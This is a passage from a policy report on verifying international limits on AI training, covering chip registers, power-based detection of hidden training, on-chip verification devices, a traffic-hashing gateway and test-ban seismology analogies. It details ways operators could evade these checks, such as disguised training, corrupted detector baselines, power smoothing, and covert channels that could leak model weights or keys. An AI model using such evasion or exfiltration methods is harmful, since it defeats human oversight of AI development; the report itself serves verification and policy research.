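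Inspectors therefore need the register to find hidden chips, and at present too many are missing from the public record. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them, but its catalogue of large data centres gives the locations of only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving about a million unaccounted for. If those were all equivalent to H100s, they could carry out 34 runs of 10²⁶ operations at once. A single run needs 0.14% of the world's chips, so even a register that was 99% complete could miss enough chips for a run.

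Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that finding hidden chips is the part of verification most likely to fail, and that existing proposals cover it in less detail than the monitoring of known sites. The problem should shrink if a register records every new chip, because the hidden stock could no longer grow and would gradually become outdated. Governments would therefore be least certain about hidden chips at the start of an agreement, when they have to decide whether to sign.

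Checking the registered chips would take few people. In Shavit's scheme each chip saves a snapshot about once every ten days, so over 30 days a chip in a forbidden run has a 95% chance of holding evidence. If the run uses a fraction q of all chips, inspectors who examine n chips at random will miss the run with probability (1 − 0.95q)ⁿ. To be safe, Shavit assumes that a cheat's chips work at full speed, so 10²⁶ operations in 30 days would take about 39,000 chips, or 0.19% of the world total. For a 90% chance of finding at least one, inspectors must examine about 1,270 chips every 30 days, or 15,000 a year. Shavit thinks one person could check 1,000 a year, so fifteen inspectors would be enough.

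Shavit estimated that detecting runs of 10²⁵ operations would take 232 inspectors, assuming ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. The IAEA had 280 inspectors in 2021. Strictly, the estimate covers only runs of at least twice the legal limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't show a violation. It also depends on a complete register of chips and on the chips' records being accurate.

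If the chips do not record snapshots, inspectors have to rely on the totals, and a larger legal industry makes a forbidden run harder to detect. A company with 100,000 chips has 36.5 million chip-days a year, and the forbidden run would use 8% of them. At a company with a million chips, it would use 0.8%. Assuming 50% efficiency instead of 40% changes the estimate for a declared run by 20%, which is more than either share. Legal computing therefore hides a forbidden run much as earthquakes hid small explosions, except that the amount of legal computing is growing.

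### The same ability from less computation

The size of a training run is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and the proxy gets worse over time. Scher and Thiergart cite a 2024 estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability by about two thirds each year. At that rate, a model that takes 29,000 H100s to train today would take 9,600 next year, fewer than satellites can reliably detect, and about 1,100 in three years. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year, so the two trends together would cut the power needed from 30 MW to about 6 MW in one year and little more than 1 MW in two.

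If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, then after 14 months developers can do about 3.6 times as much with the computation a limit allows. The Nevada formula was wrong about large Soviet tests by about the same factor. Seismologists could work out a correction once and keep using it, because the rock in Kazakhstan stayed the same. A correction to a compute limit would need regular updates as algorithms improved, and companies keep their best algorithms secret. An outdated limit would permit models as capable as those that governments had meant to stop, whereas the error in the Nevada formula could lead to false accusations.

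Developers can improve a model after its main training run by training it further, so one of the eight proposals adds a separate limit of 10²³ operations for this. But 29 H100s could do that much in 100 days, and that is far too few chips to detect from outside. Many models also give better answers if they do more computing on each question. Anyone who copies a finished model can run it with much less equipment than its developers needed to train it, and Shavit notes that ordinary graphics cards can be enough.

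Governments could lower the limit every year, but each reduction would bring more companies under inspection and make hidden sites harder to find. Cutting the limit to a third would triple the number of inspections Shavit's method needs. The problem is less serious if governments care mainly about the most capable models at any given time. Better algorithms also help those with the most chips, so the leading models would probably still come from large and visible clusters. Baker and colleagues accept that no fixed limit can last. They see verification as a way to gain time for governments to understand new abilities and prepare defences before those abilities spread.

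Inspectors could recalibrate the limit using Shavit's transcripts, which include the finished model, much as seismologists calibrate with explosions of known yield. They could test each declared model in the trusted cluster, compare its abilities with the computation used to train it, and adjust the limit. This would not reveal a better algorithm that a country used only in secret.

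## Recognising AI training from the current a chip draws

Methods for checking declared computation rely heavily on records from the operator's own machines. A sensor on a chip's power cable could give inspectors evidence that the operator cannot edit. The current follows different patterns for different kinds of work, so it may show whether a chip is training a model or running a finished one. Researchers tested this idea in three experiments in 2026. Their work is AI verification's closest parallel to test-ban seismology, where analysts also had to use the shape of a signal to tell forbidden events from permitted ones.

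### Why training leaves a trace

Each training step has three phases. The forward pass runs examples through the model and is the only phase that inference uses. The backward pass computes how much each parameter contributed to the error, and the optimizer update then changes the parameters.

The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training on a piece of text uses about three times as much energy as running it through a finished model. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) argues that an operator can change when the chip uses this energy but cannot avoid using it without training less. The argument is sound, but a long stretch of inference can use as much energy as a short stretch of training, and an inspector who sees only the energy does not know how much text the chip processed.

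Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, found that the optimizer update distinguishes training more clearly than the other phases do. They expect the chip to spend this phase mostly moving numbers in and out of memory, which leaves less work for its arithmetic units. The current dips briefly at each update, and inference has no such phase. The phases differ most in the slow variations of the current, below 200 cycles a second. Detectors therefore compare the strength of slow and fast variations, much as seismologists compare surface waves with body waves to tell explosions from earthquakes.

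### Learning from examples or from declarations

One way to build a detector is to record many runs of training, inference and other work, label each one, and have a program learn the differences. This classifier can pick out training even if the operator declares nothing. But the examples have to resemble what the chip will actually run, and the classifier may miss training that is disguised in a way the researchers did not anticipate.

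The alternative is to train the detector only on the work the operator has declared. Inspectors record the chip's current while it does that work, and the detector raises an alarm whenever the current differs from that recording. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) calls this a signature check. It needs no examples of forbidden work, and it should be harder to fool because hidden training has to look like the specific work declared.

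An alarm from a signature check means only that the chip did something undeclared. In Kimpson's test, the detector was in alarm 99.8% of the time while the chip ran undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. An agreement relying on this method would therefore have to require operators to declare every kind of work their chips run.

### Three experiments

| | Gargiulo and Kulp | Rahman and Tajdari | Kimpson |
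|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Current in the power cable | Nine readings from the chip's own sensors | Current in the power cable |
| Readings per second | 10 million | 1 | 200,000 |
| Chips | One NVIDIA H200 | Nine NVIDIA types | One NVIDIA H200 |
| Recordings | 930 traces of 5 seconds, plus 680 of disguised training | 1,404 runs, about 117 chip-hours | 62 runs, 23.4 hours |
| Detector | Labelled examples | Labelled examples | Signature check |

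Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around a chip's power cable and recorded the current while the chip ran 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters, each doing inference and three forms of training. They also recorded 25 non-AI cases, including an idle chip. Their classifier first separates AI work from everything else, then training from inference. On language models left out of its own training data, it was right 97% of the time, whereas always answering "training" would have been right 55% of the time. It was still about 95% accurate when they kept only one reading in 256, so a much cheaper instrument might be enough.

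They then disguised training in four ways and tested each disguise against a classifier that had learned from the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises and 48 to 88% under the fourth. Adding a rule that detects the optimizer update raised the last figure to at least 98%. The disguises also made training take 1.4 to 3.3 times as long. Scher and Thiergart expected a state to accept a 30% cost readily, so the smallest of these slowdowns might not deter a determined government.

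Including disguised training among a classifier's examples can also lead to false accusations against honest operators. Gargiulo and Kulp published their recordings, so Kimpson could rebuild their classifier and test it on different data. The version trained with disguised examples labelled every recording of a chip reading users' prompts as training. The version trained without them mislabelled only 2.4% of these recordings, but completely missed one of Kimpson's hidden runs, which the other version detected. The rebuilt classifier was only 91% accurate on the original recordings, so differences in equipment and processing may have contributed to these results. Even so, inspectors would have to choose between missing violations and making false accusations, as governments did with Soviet yields.

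Rahman and Tajdari used readings that chips already take of themselves, such as power use, temperature and memory use, rather than an external probe. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the recordings that contained no training. When they left one type of chip out of the examples the classifier learned from, it was still at least 99% accurate on that type. This is encouraging for the other two experiments, which each used a single chip.

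They also held five rounds of a contest between disguises and detectors. On average, the classifier was 95% accurate on disguises it had not seen. In the hardest cases, where the disguise was designed using full knowledge of an earlier version of the classifier, it caught 43 to 87% of the training. Training on several chips at once was easier to catch, at 99.6% or more. These results assume genuine readings, but an operator who controls the chip's software could send false ones. For much the same reason, the Western experts of 1958 refused to rely on seismic stations run by a suspected country.

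Kimpson went back to the external probe and monitored a chip continuously. The detector examined overlapping five-second windows and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive windows looked unlike the reference. On the test day, the declared inference contained 192 hidden episodes of training, lasting from five seconds to four minutes. The recording cut four short, and the detector caught the other 188. The median delay was 3.0 seconds for the 141 episodes that set off a new alarm; an alarm was already on when the other 47 began. The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

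This is a good laboratory result, but a long way from a usable system. The model had only 168 million parameters and ran on one chip, whereas a run of 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 29,000 chips for 100 days. The declared work was one model answering questions or sitting idle, while a commercial operator may serve many models under changing demand. Kimpson tested five disguises, and the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained disguised training. But he did not adapt the disguises to evade the detector, as a government hiding training would, and he left out the disguise that the earlier classifiers had most often missed.

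### When the reference is wrong

A signature check depends on genuine and complete reference recordings. If inspectors forget to record some of the declared work, the detector raises alarms whenever the chip does that work. Without recordings of an idle chip, Kimpson's detector was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. He calls this a loud failure, because inspectors would at least notice it.

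The detector can also fail if the operator secretly trains a model while inspectors record the reference, because it may then learn to accept training. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of a separate batch of declared recordings would exceed it. When training makes up about 5% of that batch, the threshold rises to the level that training produces. In the experiment, a minute and a half of training among 28 minutes of declared work made the detector miss one hidden run completely. It raised no extra alarms on declared work, so inspectors would have had no warning.

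Inspectors could also cause a silent failure by accident. When Kimpson used idle recordings to set the detector's threshold but not to train it on what to accept, the detector missed all 188 episodes.

One safeguard is to run some training openly and check that the detector flags it. This would have exposed the accidental failure, when the detector flagged only 0.17% of openly run training, but not the corrupted reference, with which it still flagged more than 99% of open training while missing the hidden run. Kimpson therefore recommends testing with training that resembles the declared work as closely as hidden training would. Inspectors should also watch the reference being recorded and spread the recording over several days, since a detector using a reference from a single session wrongly flagged 29% of ordinary inference on other days.

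### How many false alarms

One false alarm every 8.8 hours seems tolerable for a single chip, but at the same rate 100,000 chips would produce about 270,000 false alarms a day (100,000 × 24 ÷ 8.8).

A single false alarm gives only a rough estimate of the rate. If false alarms occur independently, the 95% confidence range for 100,000 chips runs from about 7,000 to 1.5 million a day. The rate for busy chips is even less certain, because Kimpson's chip was idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours, including when the alarm went off. The detector ran during less than half an hour of declared inference and raised no false alarms. That is consistent with a true rate anywhere from zero to six an hour per chip, and six an hour would mean about 15 million a day across the 100,000 chips.

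Romney's highest estimate in 1959 was that 3,000 earthquakes a year could be mistaken for 5 kt explosions. At 270,000 alarms a day, the chips would set off that many in 16 minutes. Each alarm would take much less effort to investigate, since inspectors could repeat the declared work from the moment of the alarm instead of sending a team into a rival's territory. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which leads to questions rather than an accusation, but no inspectorate could follow up 270,000 alarms a day.

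A classifier has the same difficulty. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 chips are secretly training and inspectors check each chip once with Rahman and Tajdari's classifier. At its measured error rates, it would flag about 990 of those chips and 3,000 of the others, so about three out of four flags would be wrong.

To get down to ten false alarms a day on 100,000 chips, a detector could raise only one per chip every 27 years on average. Researchers could test for this fairly quickly, whereas seismologists had to wait for earthquakes to happen. If a detector monitored 1,000 chips doing declared work for 30 days without a false alarm, researchers could be 95% confident that it met this standard.

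Combining alarms from many chips may be easier. Large training runs keep thousands of chips working in step, so they should set off many alarms together. At Kimpson's rate, 1,000 chips would raise about two false alarms a minute. If these were independent, the chance of 20 in the same minute would be less than one in a trillion, and inspectors could safely ignore fewer than 20 alarms in a minute. But chips in a data centre often run the same software, and an update that changes the pattern of their declared work could make them all raise false alarms at once. None of the three experiments measured how often chips raise false alarms together, which matters more for a working system than another few points of accuracy on a single chip.

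### Watching a whole data centre

Inspectors could also put one meter on the power supply of an entire site. During a large training run, the chips compute together and then draw less power while they exchange results, so the site's power use rises and falls about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, tested whether a meter could detect this rhythm. They tracked the rhythm as it drifted, using a method from sonar and gravitational-wave searches that needed only two readings a second. In simulated readings, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

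A false-alarm rate of 1% per five minutes means about three false alarms a day at each site. When Kimpson and colleagues combined the evidence from a whole day, the rate fell to about one false alarm per thousand days. If inspectors restarted the test daily at 100 sites, they would have to explain about 37 false alarms a year. The Geneva experts of 1958 expected 20 to 100 suspicious events a year at 5 kt and above, so governments have at least considered accepting a similar burden.

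Combining the evidence also helped detect disguised training. With the best disguise found, five minutes of data revealed only 27% of the training, but a full day revealed 87% of the runs. In a small experiment, training with this disguise took 93% more computation to reach the same result.

These figures depend on how well the simulation matches a real site. Kimpson and colleagues had to invent the pattern for inference and had no measurements from a large cluster to check it against. Real equipment also has other rhythms. The power controls on one chip they measured produced a slow oscillation, and some large batches of inference may look like training.

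Grid companies have the measurements that the simulation lacks. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Jones and Vanfretti, 2026) uses more than a year of readings that the American utility Dominion Energy took at an AI training site. The pattern of power use changed noticeably within two months, so a threshold set in one season might not work in the next. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026) reports that a power swing repeating every 2.5 seconds at first looked to Dominion's engineers like a stability problem in the grid. Longer measurement showed that it came from the computing work.

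Utilities also have reasons to study these swings. *EasyRider* reports that large clusters may shed 80 to 95% of their load in a fraction of a second, every few seconds. In May 2026 NERC, the North American grid reliability body, named AI training and electric arc furnaces as the loads most likely to make the grid oscillate, according to *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026). Utilities might pay for better power measurements whatever governments decide about AI, much as the United States funded seismology whether or not it had a test-ban treaty.

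The difference is that grid companies want to remove the signal. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that the utility Southern Company limits power swings at the frequencies typical of training to 10 megawatts (MW) per site. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes software that Meta uses to smooth the power draw of a 150 MW data centre with 83,000 chips. The software removed the training pulses completely and slowed the work by less than 3%.

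This weakens the argument that hiding training from a site meter is expensive. An operator would also have a good excuse for using smoothing software. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the chips and any equipment that stores energy to smooth the load, but this does not help when software on the chips does the smoothing. A probe on each chip might still detect training in that case, though none of the three chip-level experiments tested this with Meta's software. Governments that wanted to use site meters would need to reach an agreement on smoothing with grid regulators before it became universal.

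### Measuring how much computation took place

Power readings are much better for identifying the kind of work a chip did than for measuring the amount, just as seismologists under the Threshold Test Ban found large explosions easier to identify than to measure. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found that the energy an NVIDIA A100 chip uses per operation varied by a factor of 25, depending mainly on the number format.

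They then calculated how much hidden work an operator could fit in without making the total energy look suspicious. In the worst case, the readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of the chip's capacity for declared work. The figure can exceed 100% because chips perform some operations faster than others. It is an upper bound, but the researchers also constructed a case that hid 41%.

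If inspectors could repeat the declared work and impose other restrictions, the bound fell to 5.9%. If the same bound held for a site with 100,000 H100s, it would still allow up to 1.9 × 10²⁶ hidden operations a year, more than the 10²⁶ in the forbidden run. Electricity use is therefore a weak check on declared totals unless inspectors can combine it with other evidence.

### Looking for undeclared sites

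Power measurements may be more useful for finding hidden chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten considered the part of verification most likely to fail. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, studied clusters far too small for satellites to find. Sixteen H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American homes. Most businesses use much less power at night, so such a cluster would stand out on its own electricity meter.

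Utilities already look for hidden electricity use. In British Columbia, BC Hydro compared readings from different parts of its network to find cannabis growers who were stealing electricity. Parshall estimates that there were about 4,000 such sites at the peak, each drawing 20 to 40 kilowatts, and reports that the company cut the theft by more than 80%. This is a working precedent for detection at the right scale, although the growers did not have a government's resources.

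Clusters that share a meter with a large factory or office would not stand out, so inspectors would have to visit the sites that might house them. In many of Parshall's scenarios this would take about 30,000 inspections a year in the United States, roughly as many as the country's workplace safety agency carries out. A government could organise that at home, but a rival government would need access to the country's electricity records and permission for the visits.

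## Verification devices built into chips and data centres

A probe on a power cable may show that a chip is training a model, but not which chip it is or which country it is in. The chip itself could report both. Hardware-enabled mechanisms are devices or functions in or beside an AI chip that report, prove or limit what people do with it. They would give inspectors much better evidence than the probe if both sides trusted them. Trust is difficult because the host country can tamper with chips in its possession, and the country that designed them may have hidden something inside.

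*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips by how close they are to deployment. "Currently deployable" mechanisms exist as products or working prototypes. "Near-term" ones need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. The ratings come from one researcher's reading of the published literature, so they are a better guide to how developed the published designs are than to how well they would resist an attack.

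### What a chip can prove

Attestation is a signed statement by a device about what it is or what it ran. Each Nvidia H100 chip has secret keys burned into it at the factory. When the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the built-in software that controls it, has Nvidia's signature. It can then report which firmware it is running and sign the report with a key unique to that chip. Anyone who trusts Nvidia's record of keys can confirm that the report came from a genuine H100 with approved firmware. Cloud companies already use attestation to reassure customers who share machines.

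Proving what the chip computed is harder. The H100 has a trusted execution environment, a protected area where even the machine's owner cannot see or change the program. An operator could in principle use it to show that a training run stayed below a limit without revealing the model. But Ansari reports that the protection did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, and a run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 29,000 chips. Researchers have also repeatedly broken a similar protection in Intel's processors.

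Location checks, which time a chip's signed reply to a server at a known place, are closer to use. Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a 5-millisecond round trip puts the chip within 500 km of the server. The owner can delay a reply but cannot speed it up, so a slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and that the system would cost less than $1 million over several years. *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) reports that engineers have already demonstrated the method on H100s.

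An expiring licence limits a chip's use rather than reporting on it. The chip has a computing allowance that shrinks as it works, and only a signed licence from a regulator can renew it. Without a new licence, the chip stops or, in one proposal, slows to 1% of its normal speed. Ansari describes a design with 10,000 small security circuits spread across the chip, each able to stop it. At 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would add only 0.5% to the H100's 80 billion transistors. Ansari suspects they would have to be larger to resist an attacker who measures their power use or disturbs their voltage.

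The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG. Engineers would seal the AI chip and a second processor in one enclosure, and all data and instructions entering or leaving the chip would pass through the second processor. This processor could count operations, record hashes of the training data and block unlicensed work. Inspectors could also use its count as a more reliable total for compute accounting, which would help them rule out secret jobs. If anyone opened the enclosure, sensors would trigger a mechanism that erased the secret keys and might permanently disable the chip. FlexHEG's designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure. Nobody has tested one against a physical attack or published an estimate of how much it would slow the chip down.

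| Mechanism | What it could show | What exists | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation of identity | A genuine chip is running approved firmware | Ships in the H100 | Near-term |
| Attestation of work | A particular program ran on the chip | Protected area for single-chip jobs | Requires R&D |
| Location by signal delay | The chip is within a certain distance | Demonstrated on H100s | Near-term |
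| Counting operations on the chip | How much computing the chip did | Counters meant for debugging | Requires R&D |
| Expiring licences | The chip did no more than its licence allowed | Designs | Requires R&D |
| FlexHEG | Several of the above, with tamper protection | Design | Requires R&D |

The ratings for attestation and location checks assume commercial levels of security. Versions that could withstand a hostile government would also require R&D. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature, and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years to develop them and another 4 years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If the work had started in 2026, enough chips would have been in use between 2031 and 2034. Ansari expects the few countries that dominate chipmaking to lose their power to impose such devices between about 2032 and 2036, which leaves little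 time.

### Tampering and back doors

A government that owns a chip can take it to a laboratory, cut into it with an ion beam and rewire it. Ansari argues that a treaty device does not have to withstand this as long as tampering leaves marks that inspectors can find, because altering thousands of chips one at a time would be prohibitively slow and expensive.

Suppose a government altered the operation counters on 29,000 of the 100,000 chips at a site, enough for a forbidden run of 10²⁶ operations in 100 days. If the alteration left marks, inspectors who opened ten chips at random would have a 97% chance of finding at least one altered chip. Sampling would be much less useful against a firmware flaw that the owner could exploit on every chip without opening any.

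Ansari considers a back door added during design or manufacture a more serious threat, because every chip of that type would contain it. Such a back door would give the host reason to worry. A Chinese company that installed an American chip with a secret key and an expiring licence would have to trust that the chip did not leak the company's data and that the American government would not switch it off in a crisis. American inspectors would have similar trouble trusting reports from a chip designed and made in China.

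Before any verification device was compulsory, China objected that American chips might contain back doors. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator's notice gave no technical details. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips, and unnamed American experts who it said considered Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology mature. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors, and a few days later its chief security officer argued publicly against building back doors or remote off-switches into any chip. China also had commercial reasons to discourage purchases of American chips, so the summons does not show that its officials believed the allegation. But the public case against the H20 relied on what Americans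 had proposed to put into chips, and a device required by treaty would face the same suspicion.

### The Chip Security Act

The main American proposal is the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop people smuggling advanced chips to China. Members of both parties introduced it in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025, according to the advocacy group FDD Action (2026), and the Senate has a companion bill. The Senate version, as summarised in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, would have given exporters 180 days to fit chips with location checks and required them to report any chip that had been diverted or tampered with.

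The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a looser text in March 2026. According to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), it gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, hardware or "periodic on-site audits". The department could therefore enforce the law without requiring anything new in a chip. Rehman objects that owners who know when an inspection is due can move the evidence beforehand.

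That same month the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could meet the requirements. The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Congress needed specialists to tell it whether the tracking was feasible, and those who knew most worked for the company that the law would regulate.

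The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law was as part of the annual defence bill. The full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*, 2026). In November the Act was one of three chip measures that might be added to the defence bill. Lawmakers and advocates thought that spying allegations involving Nvidia had improved the measures' chances (Reuters, *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access*, 2026). Rehman expected the final text in December.

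Such a law would create a market for location checks without any agreement with China, but it could also make the same devices harder to use in an agreement. They would first be used to keep chips out of China, so China would have good reason to doubt that they were neutral under a later treaty between the two governments. China would find a remote off-switch even harder to accept. Ansari points out that even the IAEA, which works with the consent of member states, cannot switch off their reactors.

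Openness could reduce these suspicions, and FlexHEG's designers recommend building the second processor from published designs that anyone can examine. But someone could change the chip in the factory, for example by altering the chemical treatment of a few transistors, and no software update could repair that. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reports that a survey of ways to detect such changes found none that was sufficient alone against a highly capable opponent.

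### Recording what enters and leaves

Cankaya and colleagues propose a system in which neither side has to trust the other's processors. They would leave the AI chips alone and record all data entering and leaving the building. An operator could still run a forbidden job, but would struggle to get the results out unnoticed.

All the data centre's links to the outside would pass through a gateway, where a processor belonging to the inspectors would compute a hash of each batch of traffic. The inspectors would receive only the hashes, and the operator would keep the traffic. Later the inspectors would pick some hashes at random. For each one, the operator would have to produce the original questions and answers and repeat the work in a secure facility. If the operator had falsified one record in a thousand, 3,200 checks would have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record, however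 much traffic there was.

The operator would worry mainly that the inspectors' processor, which handles all the traffic, might leak secrets along with the hashes. The fibre carrying the hashes would therefore run through a passive splitter, a glass component with no electronics that divides the light between two fibres. This would give the operator an exact copy of what the inspectors receive, and the operator could recompute the hashes to confirm that nothing else was leaving. The processor might still leak secrets through the timing of its signals, so a device owned by the operator would forward the hashes at fixed intervals. The inspectors would use another splitter to check that this device had not altered the hashes.

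The inspectors would worry mainly about messages hidden in the parts of the traffic that the hashes do not cover. Every data packet has a header with fields the sender can fill in freely. A sender who chose between two port numbers a thousand times a second could transmit about 10 megabytes a day. The gateway would overwrite such fields, using random numbers because predictable ones would let hackers hijack connections. It would also hold packets briefly and release them on a fixed schedule.

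If one side supplied the random numbers, it could hide messages in them. Cankaya and colleagues solve this with a coin-flip protocol. Each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's, both devices reveal their numbers, and the gateway combines them bit by bit. The result is unpredictable as long as one side chose its number at random. Splitters then let both sides check that the gateway used the agreed values.

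Hashes can also reveal secrets if each one covers too little text. A language model produces its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, typically from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered a single token in a standard wrapper, the inspectors could hash all 200,000 possibilities and read the answer from the matches. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that one specialised chip working for a month could recover about four arbitrary tokens, or seven tokens of plausible text. They recommend at least ten tokens per packet, or one hash for every hundred packets.

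### What the gateway would miss

Cankaya and colleagues have not built the gateway, so their main results are estimates. For 100,000 chips answering questions at full speed, the operator would have to store about 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year. The disks would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of the data centre, and sensible packaging of the data could cut this by orders of magnitude. The traffic would amount to 320 gigabits a second. Cankaya and colleagues' software simulation handled 39 megabits a second, about 8,000 times less, but engineers have built similar header-scrubbing equipment for links of 100 gigabits a second. The researchers expect that a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

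The largest leak found is in the model's answers. Because of rounding differences, a repeated run may not match the original exactly, so inspectors have to tolerate some mismatch. An operator could use this tolerance to hide about 0.1 bits of data in each token. With 200,000 chips each producing 2,000 tokens a second, that comes to 40 megabits a second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days.

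This is a worst case, in which every chip answers questions at full speed and the operator controls all the answers. The leak would shrink towards zero if inspectors could repeat the chips' calculations exactly. In April 2026 the Chinese company DeepSeek published software that makes a large model's calculations reproducible, apparently with little loss of speed. A treaty that relied on the gateway would probably have to require such software, so AI engineers would be as necessary as hardware specialists.

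Operators could also leak data by faking hardware failures. A cluster of 200,000 chips might have 96 genuine failures a day, and the point at which an answer breaks off could carry up to 13 bits, which gives roughly 1,000 bits a day. Smuggling out a large model at this rate would take millions of years, but 1,000 bits is enough for almost four encryption keys of the common 256-bit length. The gateway therefore offers little protection against a secret computation with a short answer, such as breaking a code. Cankaya and colleagues accept that nobody can block every small leak and would rely on other checks, such as compute accounting, to find the secret computation.

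The scheme also assumes that data can leave only through the gateway. Inspectors would have to rule out radio signals, messages sent along power lines and signals carried by heat, in a building that the other side controls. Cankaya and colleagues leave this problem to others. Their design does not limit hidden messages coming in, and it deals mainly with data centres that process customers' queries. Most of the traffic in a training run stays inside the building, where the gateway would not record it, so they plan separate taps for it. The gateway is still near the start of the path from a proposal on paper to use by states, although many of its parts are already on sale.

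### The sealed stations of 1962

Test-ban scientists had faced a simpler version of this problem. Richards and Zavales trace one solution to a 1962 conference in London, part of the Pugwash series of meetings between scientists from East and West. Three American and three Soviet scientists there proposed automatic seismic stations with sealed recorders, soon called "black boxes". The control posts planned in 1958 would have put foreign staff permanently on Soviet soil, whereas a sealed station needed only occasional visitors. The seal was supposed to stop the host from tampering with the record, a danger Western experts had feared in 1958.

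An American paper from January 1963, attached to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 16, among Foster, Fedorenko, and Tsarapkin*, describes how such stations might work in the United States. Each would have two sets of seismometers, for fast and slow vibrations, and enough storage for two or three months of recordings. Couriers from the other side would collect them. Most of the stations would stand next to existing American ones, so that Soviet scientists could compare the sealed record with the data the Americans sent them.

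The gateway's hashes would serve the same purpose as sealed seismic recorders. In both schemes, the host keeps or supplies most of the data, and the visitor has a small independent record that would expose a false account. The Soviet Union had 73 permanent seismic stations and offered to send their data to an international centre. A few sealed recorders could have made those data much more believable without a foreign station at every site.

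Monitoring with the gateway is harder because its recordings are more sensitive than a seismic station's. Ground motion reveals little that a host wants to hide, other than a nuclear test, so the couriers could take the recordings home. A data centre's traffic contains customers' messages and commercial secrets, which is why Cankaya and colleagues need hashes, splitters and a secure facility for repeating the work. A sealed station also records waves from an explosion hundreds of kilometres away, whereas a gateway provides no information about undeclared data centres.

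The Soviet Union offered three sealed stations as a replacement for on-site inspections and said that international staff could help install them. Western governments thought the stations useful but insufficient. A British minister told Parliament in December 1962 that they could help detect events and, to some degree, identify them, but that some on-site inspection would still be necessary because they could not identify every event (Hansard, 1962).

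At the meeting on 16 January, the American negotiator William Foster said that three stations would not be enough. With more stations, fewer events would go unidentified, so fewer inspections would be needed. Stations closer to an event would also locate it more precisely, which would reduce the area that inspectors had to search. The Soviet delegate Nikolai Fedorenko asked for specific figures. According to the U.S. State Department's record, Foster doubted that there was an exact relationship between stations and inspections and said that the numbers also depended on political judgements. When the talks ended two weeks later, the two sides had exchanged measurements of background noise and suggestions for sites, but they still disagreed about the number of stations and inspections.

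## Proving that a model evaluation was real

Meters, devices and records can show how much computing took place and of what kind, but not whether the resulting model is dangerous. For that, an agreement would need tests of the model itself, called evaluations. If a government reported that its newest model gave no useful help in a test on biological weapons, a rival might doubt that anyone ran the test on that model, or might accept that the test was genuine but doubt that it measured the danger.

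Scher and Thiergart name three requirements for a credible evaluation: the right model, a procedure that is secure for both sides, and a test that works. In 2024 they expected basic tools for the first two to arrive soon, though perhaps not tools that could withstand a hostile government. They were less hopeful about the tests, because the science of evaluation was still young.

### What each side has to hide

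The developer will not hand over the model's parameters, and the tester has to keep the questions secret, because a developer who knew the questions could train the model to give harmless answers. If the evaluation tests knowledge of weapons, the answers may need protection too, since a good answer would help someone make a weapon.

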